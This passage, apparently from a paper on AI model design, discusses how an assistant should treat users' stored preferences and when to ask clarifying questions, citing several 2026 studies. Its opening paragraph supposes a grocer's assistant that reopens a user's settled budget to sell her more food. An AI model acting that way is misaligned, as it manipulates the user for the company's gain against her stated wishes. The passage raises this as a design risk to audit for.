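A company could move the line between circumstances and values to suit itself. At the checkout, a grocer's assistant might treat a user's $60 budget as open to change, to sell her more food, while treating her love of expensive cheese as fixed. This would break the rule, since she has settled her budget and didn't ask to reconsider it. An auditor could check whether the assistant reopens entries more often when doing so increases sales. But the rule works only if someone checks. A permanent line has the same weakness, because the company could label the budget a "preference" from the start.

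Users may also find it hard to predict what an assistant will do with an entry. Someone who asks for short answers can't foresee that a model will drop a safety warning months later. A permanent label wouldn't make this much easier, since a user who knows that the assistant has filed "I keep kosher" under values still doesn't know which box it will tick on a reply card. It helps more if the assistant tells her when it acts on an entry, because she can then see what it assumed and correct it.

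Constant questions would burden users, though the rule already accounts for the burden of each one. Fewer questions can also be enough. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only questions that affect the task and users can answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models with about the same accuracy could differ substantially in when they stopped asking.

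Asking users about their preferences can also make them less likely to notice mistakes in the assistant's answers. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, for instance whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two of the three answers each person received from the assistant broke a stated requirement, such as the deadline. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of the faulty ones. They were most likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision that a question had covered.

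The mistakes involved requirements that were already fixed, which the questions didn't cover. Asking people about matters that are still open can therefore make them less careful about those requirements. An assistant could list the fixed requirements beside its answer so that users can check them, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. Until someone does, designers should count the loss of attention as a drawback of asking.

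### Letting users label their own entries

Some of these objections would be weaker if users labelled their own entries "always apply", "ask me first" or "don't assume". A company couldn't easily move a boundary users had set themselves, and users would know where it was. Labels would also allow for differences between people. One user might want the assistant to ask about every meal away from home, while another, who never eats outside a kosher kitchen, might find the question annoying.

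But a label has the same problem as any permanent classification, because the user chooses it before she knows what she will ask for. Li and colleagues describe someone who wants technical terms when she studies medicine for an exam and plain words when she has a medical emergency. If she had marked "use technical language" as "always apply", the assistant would use technical terms during the emergency too. Many users would also never label anything.

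A system can let users separate lasting facts from temporary ones without filling in a form. *Jarvis* (2026), a paper about a voice assistant, gives the example of someone who usually spends forty dollars but says "only sixty tonight". The system uses sixty for that evening's task and keeps forty in the profile unless the user explicitly corrects it.

A label should probably be the default, with the request overriding it in limited cases. An "always apply" label would remove the question about the reply card, but it shouldn't stop the assistant from discussing both sides if the user asks whether to give up keeping kosher, since she has reopened the matter by asking.

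### Can a line drawn for a purpose be principled?

Choosing a purpose already involves values. A designer who leaves the question about keeping kosher open thinks that people should decide such things for themselves, and someone who believes that God requires Jews to keep kosher may disagree. This objection is correct, but a line can depend on a value and still have good reasons behind it. The strongest case for calling such a line principled is:

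1. The line exists so that an assistant can act on what a user has settled without settling other matters for her.
2. Designers can justify this purpose to users, because people with very different convictions have reason to want such an assistant.
3. Given the purpose, whether a user has settled something is a fact about her, and a designer can be wrong about it.
4. The line is therefore not arbitrary, even though another purpose would move it.

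Fitness tests work similarly. Someone's eyesight may be good enough for driving a car but not for flying an airliner. The standard depends on the purpose, but an examiner can't set it wherever she likes, because poor eyesight causes accidents whatever she thinks.

In this argument, a boundary can be principled without sorting items the same way for every purpose, and more than one boundary can be justified. Suppose the user installs an app from her synagogue because she wants help keeping kosher when she is tempted to stop. If she asks it whether to give up, she may want encouragement. The app would then take the rule as given, whereas a general assistant asked the same question should leave that choice open.

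A defender can answthat each line is right for its purpose, and that the lines differ because the user chose the two assistants for different reasons. A critic can reply that this is only a pragmatic boundary with a good justification. A designer can't tell where the line belongs without knowing what she wants the assistant for, because her stored entry and her question are the same in both cases.
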